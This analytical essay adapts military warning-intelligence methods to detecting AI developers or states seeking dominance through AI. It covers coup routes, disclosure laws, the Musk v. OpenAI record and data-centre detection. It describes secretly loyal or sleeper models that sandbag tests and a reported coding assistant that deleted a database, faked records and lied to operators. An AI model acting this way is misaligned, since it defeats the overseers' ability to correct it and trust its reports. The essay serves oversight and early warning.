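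Grabo suggests five questions for judging whether a state will attack. Is its leadership committed to the objective? Could force achieve it? Does the state have the means, or will it soon? Have its other options run out? Is the risk tolerable? For the invasion of Czechoslovakia, she answers yes to all five. The same questions work fairly well for AI developers if "an attack" is replaced with "an AI-based bid for dominance". For a laboratory level with its competitors, the answers on means and risk would be no. If it pulled far ahead, both answers could change within a year even if its leaders' aims did not.

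The questions assume that the actor calculates sensibly, and Grabo gives the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 as an exception. The risk was extremely high, which made the move hard to predict, and she attributes it to a gross Soviet misjudgment of how the United States would react. A developer that overestimated its lead might make a similar mistake. When there is reason to suspect irrationality, Grabo also asks whether the leaders are so obsessed with the goal that they might try for it against the odds.

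### Three routes from advanced AI to power

To find steps that only a dominance seeker would need, an observer has to work out how one might succeed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought research report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, does this for a small group that wants to seize control of a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. The report suggests that a successful coup in the country that leads in AI, meaning the United States and possibly China in future, could let the plotters go on to control the rest of the world. A company seeking dominance would probably need something like a coup, since its own government could otherwise stop it. A state would not need one, though a faction within the state might.

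The first route is AI that is openly loyal to a few leaders. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI systems replace those people and obey one person, that check on the leader's power disappears. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a laboratory replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that will follow any legal instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits too, but managers reply that these would harm productivity. In another, an army buys robots designed to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

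This route leaves written traces, because someone has to specify whose orders the AI obeys and what it does when an order is illegal. Laboratories publish some of these rules, and legislatures can ask to see the terms on which an army buys AI. An observer can also watch whether AI is replacing the people who could refuse an order, such as security staff, auditors and military lawyers, and whether people resign over it. The innocent explanations are lower cost and greater speed. A head of state may also have a legitimate claim to command the army's machines.

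A second route uses secret loyalties. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. Eventually the armed forces could buy systems that will turn on them. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Researchers at Forethought judged in April 2025 that secretly planting such a loyalty in a prominent model would still be very difficult because it took so much technical work. They expect it to become much easier once AI does that work and few humans review it.

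By the time an army tests a product it is buying, the AI systems that built the product may already be disloyal and trying to help it pass. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to detect the disloyalty at that stage. They have a better chance of noticing, years earlier, that someone is removing the safeguards that would have caught it. They can ask whether independent auditors may examine the training data and code, whether human staff still review changes to both, and whether the laboratory's security rules also apply to its executives.

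The third route is exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought expects access to narrow both across and within projects. Rising costs, faster progress and government centralisation may leave only one or a few leading projects, and fewer people within each may be able to use the strongest models. Laboratories already use models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of months could mean an enormous gap in capability. Executives might demand unmonitored access to save time or reduce legal liability, and heads of state might demand it for national security. A group with such access could design weapons without human engineers who might reveal the work, hack an army's autonomous systems, or get better political advice than any of its opponents.

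Some traces of this route are visible from outside, such as a widening gap between what a developer uses and what it lets others use, or a large amount of computing power with no known purpose. Others, like an executive's private access, would normally come out only through staff. The group could also conceal how good its systems are. The authors point out that American developers had no general duty to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests. A model that performs much worse than its computing power would suggest deserves a closer look, although failed training runs are common and could also explain the result.

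Forethought offers scenarios and reasoning about what could happen, not evidence that any developer is on one of these routes. All three routes also depend on AI well beyond what existed when Forethought wrote. These limits matter less for choosing indicators than for estimating a probability. The removal of any safeguard that Forethought recommends can serve as an indicator. These safeguards include audits for hidden loyalties, security that works against senior executives, sharing capabilities with several independent groups, and buying military AI from several suppliers. The absence of a safeguard is weak evidence, because a developer that never had it may just be busy or short of money. It is more worrying if leaders abolish a working safeguard over the objections of the people who ran it.

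Grabo thought it "ridiculous and grossly unfair" to expect intelligence services to predict coups, since a few people, or even one, can plot them in secret. An AI-enabled coup might be a little easier to foresee, because it would take technical preparation that engineers, auditors or disgruntled former employees could reveal. That advantage will shrink as AI takes over the engineers' and auditors' work.

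### An existing list for AI systems

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply the procedure to a related problem in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They look for signs that an AI system is exceeding its authorised limits so far that its operators could no longer prevent or undo the harm. They study the behaviour of AI systems, not the intentions of the companies that make them.

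They keep the distinction between indicators and indications. An indicator is a theoretical behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of it, whether in a laboratory or in ordinary use. They propose seven categories of indicator:

- scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to behave well
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
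- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour during use

The authors find documented cases in all seven. They also propose a scale of warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control has fundamentally failed. At level 1 the behaviour appears only in research, and at level 2 isolated incidents occur in real use. Level 4 combines widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

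One case described by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shows how hard it is to count indications. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this event. It therefore has most of the features of level 4, although it was isolated and quickly contained. Anyone who added up the indications would count the same failure three times. Observers of developers could make the same mistake, because a single reorganisation could end an audit, close a safety team and restrict access to a model on the same day.

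The institute's list has other limits. It came out of four closed-door discussions, expert interviews and two simulated crises. It covers general-purpose systems, mainly language models, and leaves out artificial general intelligence. The institute says that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. There are many cases of the worrying behaviours but none of the outcome, so nobody can check which behaviours come before it, whereas Grabo could compare her lists with actual invasions. A list for dominance-seeking by AI developers has the same weakness, and probably a worse one, because it has fewer documented cases of any kind.

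The two problems also overlap in practice. If auditors found that a model secretly favoured one executive, that would count as scheming or deception in the institute's sense, but they would still need to find out whether anybody had put the loyalty there. If an AI system broke into a competitor's network without instructions, the break-in could easily look like an attack ordered by its developer. An observer should therefore consider a sixth explanation, that nobody intended the AI system's behaviour, before treating that behaviour as evidence about the developer.

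### Twelve indicators of dominance-seeking

The ratings in the table are judgments, not measurements. Visibility is high if public sources are enough to detect the act, medium if a regulator, journalist or satellite would have a fair chance of detecting it, and low if it would take an insider or a spy. Separation is high if few explanations other than dominance-seeking fit the act well, and low if all of them do. An early indicator would appear well before the developer has a commanding lead, a middle one while it is pulling ahead, and a late one when it is nearly ready to use its advantage.

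| What the developer does | Visibility | Separation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys far more chips and power than its competitors | High | Low | Early |
| Rejects a limit that would bind its rivals equally and that all sides could check | High | Medium | Early |
| Hides a large data centre from its regulators or legislature | Medium | Medium | Early |
| Ends independent audits of training data and code after allowing them | Medium | Medium | Early to middle |
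| Turns away paying customers to keep computing power for itself | Medium | Medium | Middle |
| Shows outside testers only weaker models than it uses itself | Medium | Medium | Middle |
| Rewrites its AI's rules so that one leader's orders outrank the law | Medium | High | Middle |
| Gives a few leaders unmonitored use of its best model and shuts out its own safety staff | Low | High | Middle |
| Presses to be an army's only supplier of AI and resists inspection | Medium | Medium | Middle to late |
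| Funds and staffs a plan to shut down all other AI projects | Low | High | Middle to late |
| Sabotages a competitor's AI project | Low | Medium | Late |
| Develops the means to disable other countries' nuclear forces | Low | High for a company, medium for a state | Late |

The easier an act is to see, the less it tends to separate the explanations. The table includes chip purchases mainly to illustrate this, because they attract a lot of attention but would happen under every explanation. Among the acts with high separation, outsiders have a fair chance of seeing only a change to the AI's rules, and only if the developer publishes the rules or somebody leaks them. Observers who can influence policy might therefore learn more from a law requiring developers to publish those rules than from better satellite pictures of data centres.

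Several of the ratings are medium because developers with other motives might act the same way. Turning away customers is the closest equivalent to an army cancelling its routine training, because the developer gives up something it normally wants. But a profit-seeker might also turn customers away for a while if it thought that using the chips for its own research would earn more later. A defensive racer might reject a mutual limit because it doubts that anyone could check its rival's compliance. Rejecting a limit is stronger evidence of dominance-seeking if the developer also refuses to say what checks would satisfy it. A defensive racer might even sabotage a competitor it believed was about to dominate.

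Some ratings depend on whether the developer is a company or a state. Governments routinely hide military installations, so a secret data centre is less surprising in a state programme than in a company that tells its regulator it has none. Work on disabling nuclear forces would be very suspicious in a company without a government contract, but less suspicious in a nuclear-armed state, which may hope to limit damage in a war.

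No single row would justify a confident judgment. A cluster of medium indicators deserves more attention, especially if they come from different sources and a chronology shows that they began together, but the observer then has to look for a common cause. For example, a new government secrecy order could end a laboratory's audits, restrict its outside testers and hide its new data centre within a month, even if the laboratory's leaders opposed the order. The three indicators would then count as a single piece of evidence about the government, not the laboratory.

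The observer should also write down what would count against dominance-seeking, such as the developer selling its best model widely soon after training it, or continuing an awkward audit that it is free to stop. Grabo uses the term "negative indications" for things that analysts expect before an attack and can establish have not happened. She insisted on separating these from cases where analysts have no information. A lack of evidence for a hidden data centre is reassuring only if somebody has looked in a way that would probably have found one.

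Developers can also read lists like this and avoid the listed behavior. Some of the avoidance would be cosmetic. But a developer would make a secret bid for dominance much harder to carry out if, to look innocent, it kept its auditors, monitored its executives' use of AI and was one of several companies supplying an army.

### Where the military comparison breaks down

Warning analysts could learn from decades of wars and study how a particular army trained and mobilised, but no AI developer has ever made a bid for decisive strategic advantage. Of Grabo's three sources of indicators, an observer can therefore rely mostly on logic, supplemented by rough analogies to coups and arms races. This makes the explanations and indicators above more speculative than a list of indicators for an invasion, and an observer should expect a real case to include steps that nobody had thought of.

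The best military indicator is also much less useful for judging an AI developer. Grabo treated a large build-up beyond what an area's defence could reasonably require as a probable preparation for attack, but nobody knows how many chips a developer could reasonably require. Idle tanks cost a government money, whereas a developer can rent out its chips or use them to serve customers, so even a huge purchase has an ordinary commercial purpose. Outsiders may also see nothing when a developer changes what its chips are used for. An army has to move towards a border before it invades, but a developer can switch a data centre from answering customers' questions to looking for weaknesses in a foreign network within a day, without moving any machines.

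Haste is another poor indicator. Grabo thought urgency distinguished most real preparations for war from exercises and shows of force, although she noted that North Korea attacked in 1950 without any sign of urgency. But AI developers are nearly always in a hurry. A laboratory that cancels holidays and suddenly orders computing power might be about to do something drastic, or it might be responding to a competitor's announcement of a new model.

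An AI developer may also have no equivalent of an attack date. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a guide for analysts, distinguishes between surprises that follow a master plan, unplanned surprises, and slow changes that add up to a transformation. Dominance through AI could arise in any of these ways. A company might become indispensable to one ministry after another, winning each contract fairly, until the government could no longer refuse it anything. Grabo advised analysts to work back from unusual actions to the decision that must have caused them, but in a case like this they might be looking for a decision that nobody made.

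If there is a deliberate final step, it could come with very little notice. Forethought expects advanced AI systems to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, and a small group that commanded millions of them would not need to call up reservists. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan-Riekhof and Lin, 2026) similarly argues that once any new technology is in use, it may be too late to shape how people apply it. Most warnings would therefore have to rest on early and middle indicators, which distinguish less well between the rival explanations.

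What counts as normal will also change faster than it did for the Soviet army. Withholding the best model is already a weak sign. Forethought expects laboratories to restrict access more tightly as models become more dangerous, which would make it weaker still. Observers will have to re-rate their indicators every few months and should be ready to drop some that used to work.

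## Collecting evidence on a company

Most of what outsiders can easily collect on an AI company is material the company chose to publish. Evidence tends to be better when the company had less control over what was disclosed. A report required by law is better evidence than a charter, and a private email released under a court order is better evidence than either.

The best record of what the leaders of an AI company privately wanted comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*. In August 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two of his co-founders, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. He accused them of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. The dispute is about money and corporate structure, but the court record includes what the founders told each other about who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI). Outsiders can compare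 that with what the company told the public at the time.

### Charters, ownership and spending

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounted OpenAI's founding promises in the January 2026 order that sent a lawsuit against the company to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). In December 2015, the founders said that the technology would benefit the public, that they would seek to open-source it, and that they were not organising OpenAI for anyone's private gain. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

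A company that secretly wanted dominance could have published the same charter as OpenAI did in 2018, because making its promises required no sacrifice. OpenAI's founders had argued in private about concentrated power seven months earlier, so the charter reflected a real concern, but readers at the time could not have known that.

Public statements can also lag behind private thinking. OpenAI said in the charter that it expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, had written in a 2016 email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The public first saw that email when OpenAI released it in March 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.

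Changes in ownership and governance are better evidence because they move money and legal rights, but they are easy to misread. OpenAI's non-profit board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023, yet he was back within days. An observer relying on the organisation chart would have overestimated the board's power over him.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a developer's capability from its spending, but very little about its aims. In July 2017 Sutskever proposed that OpenAI expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In the same email he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had about 100,000 processors, and he hoped that one new chip would put OpenAI on an almost equal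 footing with Google. Without that context, the quoted phrase sounds like a plan for dominance. An outsider who saw only the invoices would have learned that a small laboratory was buying chips, and even one who read the whole email could not have told whether Sutskever wanted to catch up with Google or get far ahead of everyone.

Outsiders may soon get better information. In May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, were all planning stock-market listings, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. American listing rules would require them to publish audited accounts and disclose who controls the shareholder votes.

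### Models that only some people can use

A company usually gives up revenue when it withholds a strong model or shares it with only a chosen few, so that decision is more informative than publishing a charter.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, only to selected partners. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Criminals could have used it to find and exploit the same kinds of bugs, which is a strong reason for limiting access. The restriction also let a private company decide who got a powerful cyber capability first. To judge whether Anthropic was trying to prevent harm or gain power, an observer would want to know whether the partners included competitors and foreign organisations with software to defend, and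 whether Anthropic widened access as the danger fell.

Exclusive licences can reveal more. After reports in September 2020 that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Notes in the court record from a meeting of Microsoft executives the following month include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge presumed to refer to OpenAI. Musk's guess from public information was fairly close to how Microsoft executives talked in private, although he knew OpenAI better than most outsiders. Altman described the relationship differently at trial, testifying that Microsoft may commercialise only what OpenAI commercialises and gets nothing that OpenAI holds back for safety.

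### What the law makes companies disclose

A company can say nothing about a model it uses only internally, unless the law requires disclosure. The main disclosure rules are recent. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, lists in its *Notes* a guide for laboratory staff that covers four of them: California's SB 53, the European Union's code of practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

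California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model they release. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

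The provision most useful for judging hidden aims requires large developers to regularly send the same office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This partly fills a gap that Forethought's researchers had pointed out a few months before the law passed. But the company writes the summaries, and they go to officials, not the public. The law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in losses. Executives who quietly used an internal model to gain power over a government might never cause such an incident.

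The European code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a risk framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models, while the public gets summaries at most. The code singles out four risks for close attention: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The list does not include a developer's own leaders seizing power. But the code also calls for developers to explain how they intend a model to prioritise conflicting principles and instructions. That explanation ought to include any rule putting one executive's orders above the law, though a developer would leave out a loyalty it wanted to keep secret.

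A developer could lie in any of these reports. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum fine is a million dollars per violation, which is trivial for a company that expects to dominate the world. The reports are more likely to help indirectly, because employees have to write them, and an employee who knows that a report is false has something specific to complain about.

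### People who leave and people who speak out

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees who manage critical safety risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An engineer who notices something strange but doesn't manage those risks gets less protection.

Silence from former staff is hard to interpret. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Before the report, an outsider might have found the lack of public complaints reassuring without knowing about the agreements.

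Insiders' accounts may be accurate and still reflect their interests. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about the February 2018 meeting at which Musk told the staff he was leaving. Achiam recalled that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared what someone else would do with it, and that Musk called him a "jackass" for objecting that this was unsafe. If that is right, Musk was thinking like a defensive racer. But Achiam was speaking for OpenAI's side more than eight years later, and he has a stake in the company worth over $50 million.

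The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that several witnesses, including former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings. An observer who finds Toner and McCauley credible should give less weight to Altman's assurances. But their testimony is weak evidence of what he would do with great power, since people can be evasive for many reasons.

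### What the public knew and what the founders wrote

Court documents are stronger evidence than any of this because the people who wrote them were mostly writing to each other, not to persuade the public. The table compares what outsiders could see between 2017 and 2019 with what the exhibits and the emails OpenAI published in its defence later added.

| Date | What the public could see | What later documents add |
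|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | A non-profit with Musk and Altman as co-chairs | The founders negotiated over a for-profit company, and the talks collapsed over Musk's control of it |
| November 2017 | No change | Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit, and Brockman wrote that they wanted Musk out |
| February 2018 | Musk left the board, officially to avoid a conflict with Tesla's AI work | Musk had told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without drastic action |
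| March 2018 | No change | Altman told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns | The cap was above $250 billion, and "substantially all" of the non-profit's intellectual property moved to the subsidiary |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invested $1 billion | Microsoft received an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model, which OpenAI could not open-source in that time |

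When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, learned of Altman's plan in March 2018, he wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary a year later.

The exchange most relevant to dominance took place on 20 September 2017. OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would cost billions, and they were negotiating the terms of a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted a majority of the shares. He had also proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his share of the votes to fall quickly to about a quarter.

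Brockman and Sutskever then sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but his conduct in the negotiation had convinced them that it was very important to him. They feared he would keep it as the company approached AGI, whatever his current intentions. They reminded him that he worried about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, creating an "AGI dictatorship", and said they did too. They also asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive and how AGI fitted with his political goals. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he'd had enough.

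The email shows how hard the question is even for insiders, though it doesn't prove that Musk wanted to dominate anyone. Brockman and Sutskever had spent weeks negotiating with both men and could have asked them anything, but they still didn't know what either would do with AGI. So they stopped trying to judge Musk's character and argued against building a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to.

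Musk said he had wanted a counterweight to Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reported his testimony that he did not object to a for-profit arm but that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". Altman told the jury that Musk had at first suggested taking 90 per cent of the equity. Altman also said that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he replied that perhaps it should pass to his children.

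### Brockman's notes

The other important exhibit is a set of private notes that Brockman wrote in autumn 2017. Musk's lawyers obtained them and called them a diary. Altman and Brockman had told Musk in September that they wanted to keep the non-profit structure. On 6 November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission. He added that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

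Gonzalez Rogers thought that a reader could take these notes to mean that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. The day after her order, OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The company says that Musk was demanding that Brockman and Sutskever commit themselves to the non-profit on his terms, and that they did not accept because they thought it would be dishonest to do so and then convert the non-profit. In the longer extracts, after the remark about a lie, Brockman drafts a more guarded statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money the non-profit could raise. Sutskever also says that his preferences are "not set in stone".

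In that context, Brockman's remark about a lie looks more like an attempt to work out what he could honestly promise. The context does less to explain why he expected Musk to be right in calling them dishonest. OpenAI also chose which passages to publish, just as Musk's lawyers had.

None of the notes describes a plan to dominate the world. Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", which supports the profit-seeking explanation. The earlier email about dictatorship supports the defensive one. According to OpenAI, on 6 November he ranked three options: a for-profit with a suitable control structure, a well-funded non-profit, and quitting to start something new. This suggests the group had not made up its mind. An outsider who had obtained these papers in 2017 would have learned a lot about what the founders wanted, but would still have had to guess what they would do.

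### A verdict about timing

When a defendant asks a judge to end a case before trial, the judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the other side. Gonzalez Rogers's order therefore meant only that a jury could reasonably find that OpenAI's leaders had deceived Musk.

No jury decided whether Altman and Brockman had meant what they said. Just before the trial, Musk asked to streamline the case, and the judge agreed to let only two of his original 26 claims go forward, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). This removed the fraud claims, which depended most on whether the two men had been sincere.

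After a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The jury considered when Musk knew enough to sue, or should have known, and did not decide why the founders changed OpenAI's structure. Its finding suggests that a well-connected donor could have pieced together the important changes years before he went to court.

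A win for Musk would not have settled that either, because the law could treat a sincere change of plan as a breach or a cynical one as legal. Sam Brunson, a professor of non-profit law, told Roytburg (*Musk vs. Altman*, 2026) that it was hard to see how OpenAI had defrauded Musk unless it had explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary. The witnesses also had a great deal at stake. Musk owned a competitor, and Brockman testified that his share of OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

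The main problem with using court documents for early warning is their age. The emails about control of AGI were released seven years after the founders wrote them, and Brockman's notes after eight. They became public only because the founders fell out and one of them could afford years of litigation. Outsiders would have much less evidence about a company whose leaders stayed friends or talked instead of writing.

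### Nine months behind on capability

Outsiders can learn late even what a company is able to do, which is usually easier to observe than what it wants. AI models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, and their "loss" measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the loss of 13 of the company's models since 2022, measured on OpenAI's own code, and argued for using loss as a shared yardstick for safety. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

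Two days later METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in the trend in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A leading developer had been improving its base models at this new rate for about nine months before outsiders could measure it, and they could do so then only because the company chose to publish.

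They did have some evidence. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which owe much of their skill to a later stage of training that pretraining loss does not measure. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that the jump matched what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. That plausibly explains why progress sped up, but it would have been much harder to work out the size of the change from such remarks.

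If AI is improving fast, nine months could be long enough for a developer to gain a commanding lead and begin to use it.

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. A developer planning to surprise its rivals would have more to lose from publishing than an ordinary competitor, so such disclosures are some evidence against a secret bid for dominance. They are not strong evidence, because a company that is doing well also gains from showing investors and recruits how fast it is improving. Outsiders also cannot check a curve that a company has measured on its own private data.

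### Three acts that support opposite readings

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

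A slowdown could be a sacrifice for safety or a way for the leaders to stop others from catching up. Which is more likely depends largely on whom it would slow. Pachocki proposed that laboratories commit to common limits, based partly on loss, and that each cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. The most advanced laboratory would reach such a limit first, which supports the safety explanation if the laboratories keep their word. But a limit based on loss alone would let a company keep strengthening its models in the later stage of training. Followers would have good reason to suspect a leader that supported the limit but opposed any check on that stage.

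The second act came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move to those standards by mid-2027.

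A foreign government might reasonably be alarmed that two American companies and Washington know how to attack codes that others still rely on. But a responsible discoverer would also withhold the methods, since publishing them would help criminals. The public warning is the best evidence for the companies' account, because it gives everyone a reason to replace the affected codes, and anyone who wanted to exploit the weaknesses would prefer that nobody else did. An observer would still want to know how long each company waited before warning the public, and what the US government did in the meantime. One hint came three days before the warning, when the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new codes, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

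Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is an example of openly stated ambition. The company argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models. It says democracies need the lead so that they, rather than an authoritarian government, set the rules for AI and companies feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and it rejects the word "race" because it implies a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

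A sceptic would point out that the policy would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic denies that there is a finish line, but it expects an advantage in computing power to compound into "a durable lead in AI itself", which resembles the first step of the dominance doctrine. The paper is useful evidence of what the company's leaders believe and of a possible motive. It is weak evidence of a secret aim, because a company that sincerely feared Chinese dominance would write much the same thing. The lead would also belong to several American companies under one government, so a reader in Beijing who trusted Anthropic still wouldn't know what Washington intended to do with it.

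## Collecting evidence on a state

The documents that revealed most about OpenAI were its audited accounts and the leaders' emails disclosed through a co-founder's lawsuit. An outside observer studying a state's secret programmes has to work without equivalent documents. Satellite images, trade records, intercepted messages and informants can make up for some of the loss, particularly if the observer is another state.

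These sources are much better at showing whether a state has a covert project, meaning an AI effort whose existence, scale or purpose it hides, than at showing what the project is for. People often confuse the two, but governments keep many programmes secret, and a hidden data centre could belong to code-breakers, weapons designers or a ministry that just prefers privacy.

### Power and buildings

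Large AI projects are hard to overlook because they use so much electricity. One Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 H100s and the equipment around them draw about 130 megawatts. Supplying that much power takes a substation and large transmission lines, which are visible even in commercial satellite images.

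*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) analyzes how these traces fade as a site gets smaller. Cooling equipment is the best clue visible from above, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows from outside | Data centres of this size or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Substation, transmission lines, very large cooling plant | A small part of those in the next row |
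| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but do much worse below that. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test used only one classifier and a small sample. Intelligence agencies have better images and can combine them with other sources, so they may well be able to detect smaller sites.

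The 10-megawatt figure also rests on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against a secret project as large as the largest commercial ones, but poor evidence against one a tenth or a hundredth that size.

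Finding a site doesn't establish that it does AI work. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also be a cryptocurrency mine, of which the United States has at least 137, or a factory that runs day and night. Measuring the load more closely might help distinguish AI training from these. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to recognise this training from the site's power draw, but it relies mainly on synthetic data, in which power drops by about 30 per cent during each exchange. The power draw of a real chip measured alone varied by only about 0.4 per cent, because the strong pattern comes from many chips pausing at once. The method also needs a meter at the site or the electricity company's help,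 which a foreign observer will rarely have.

### Following the chips

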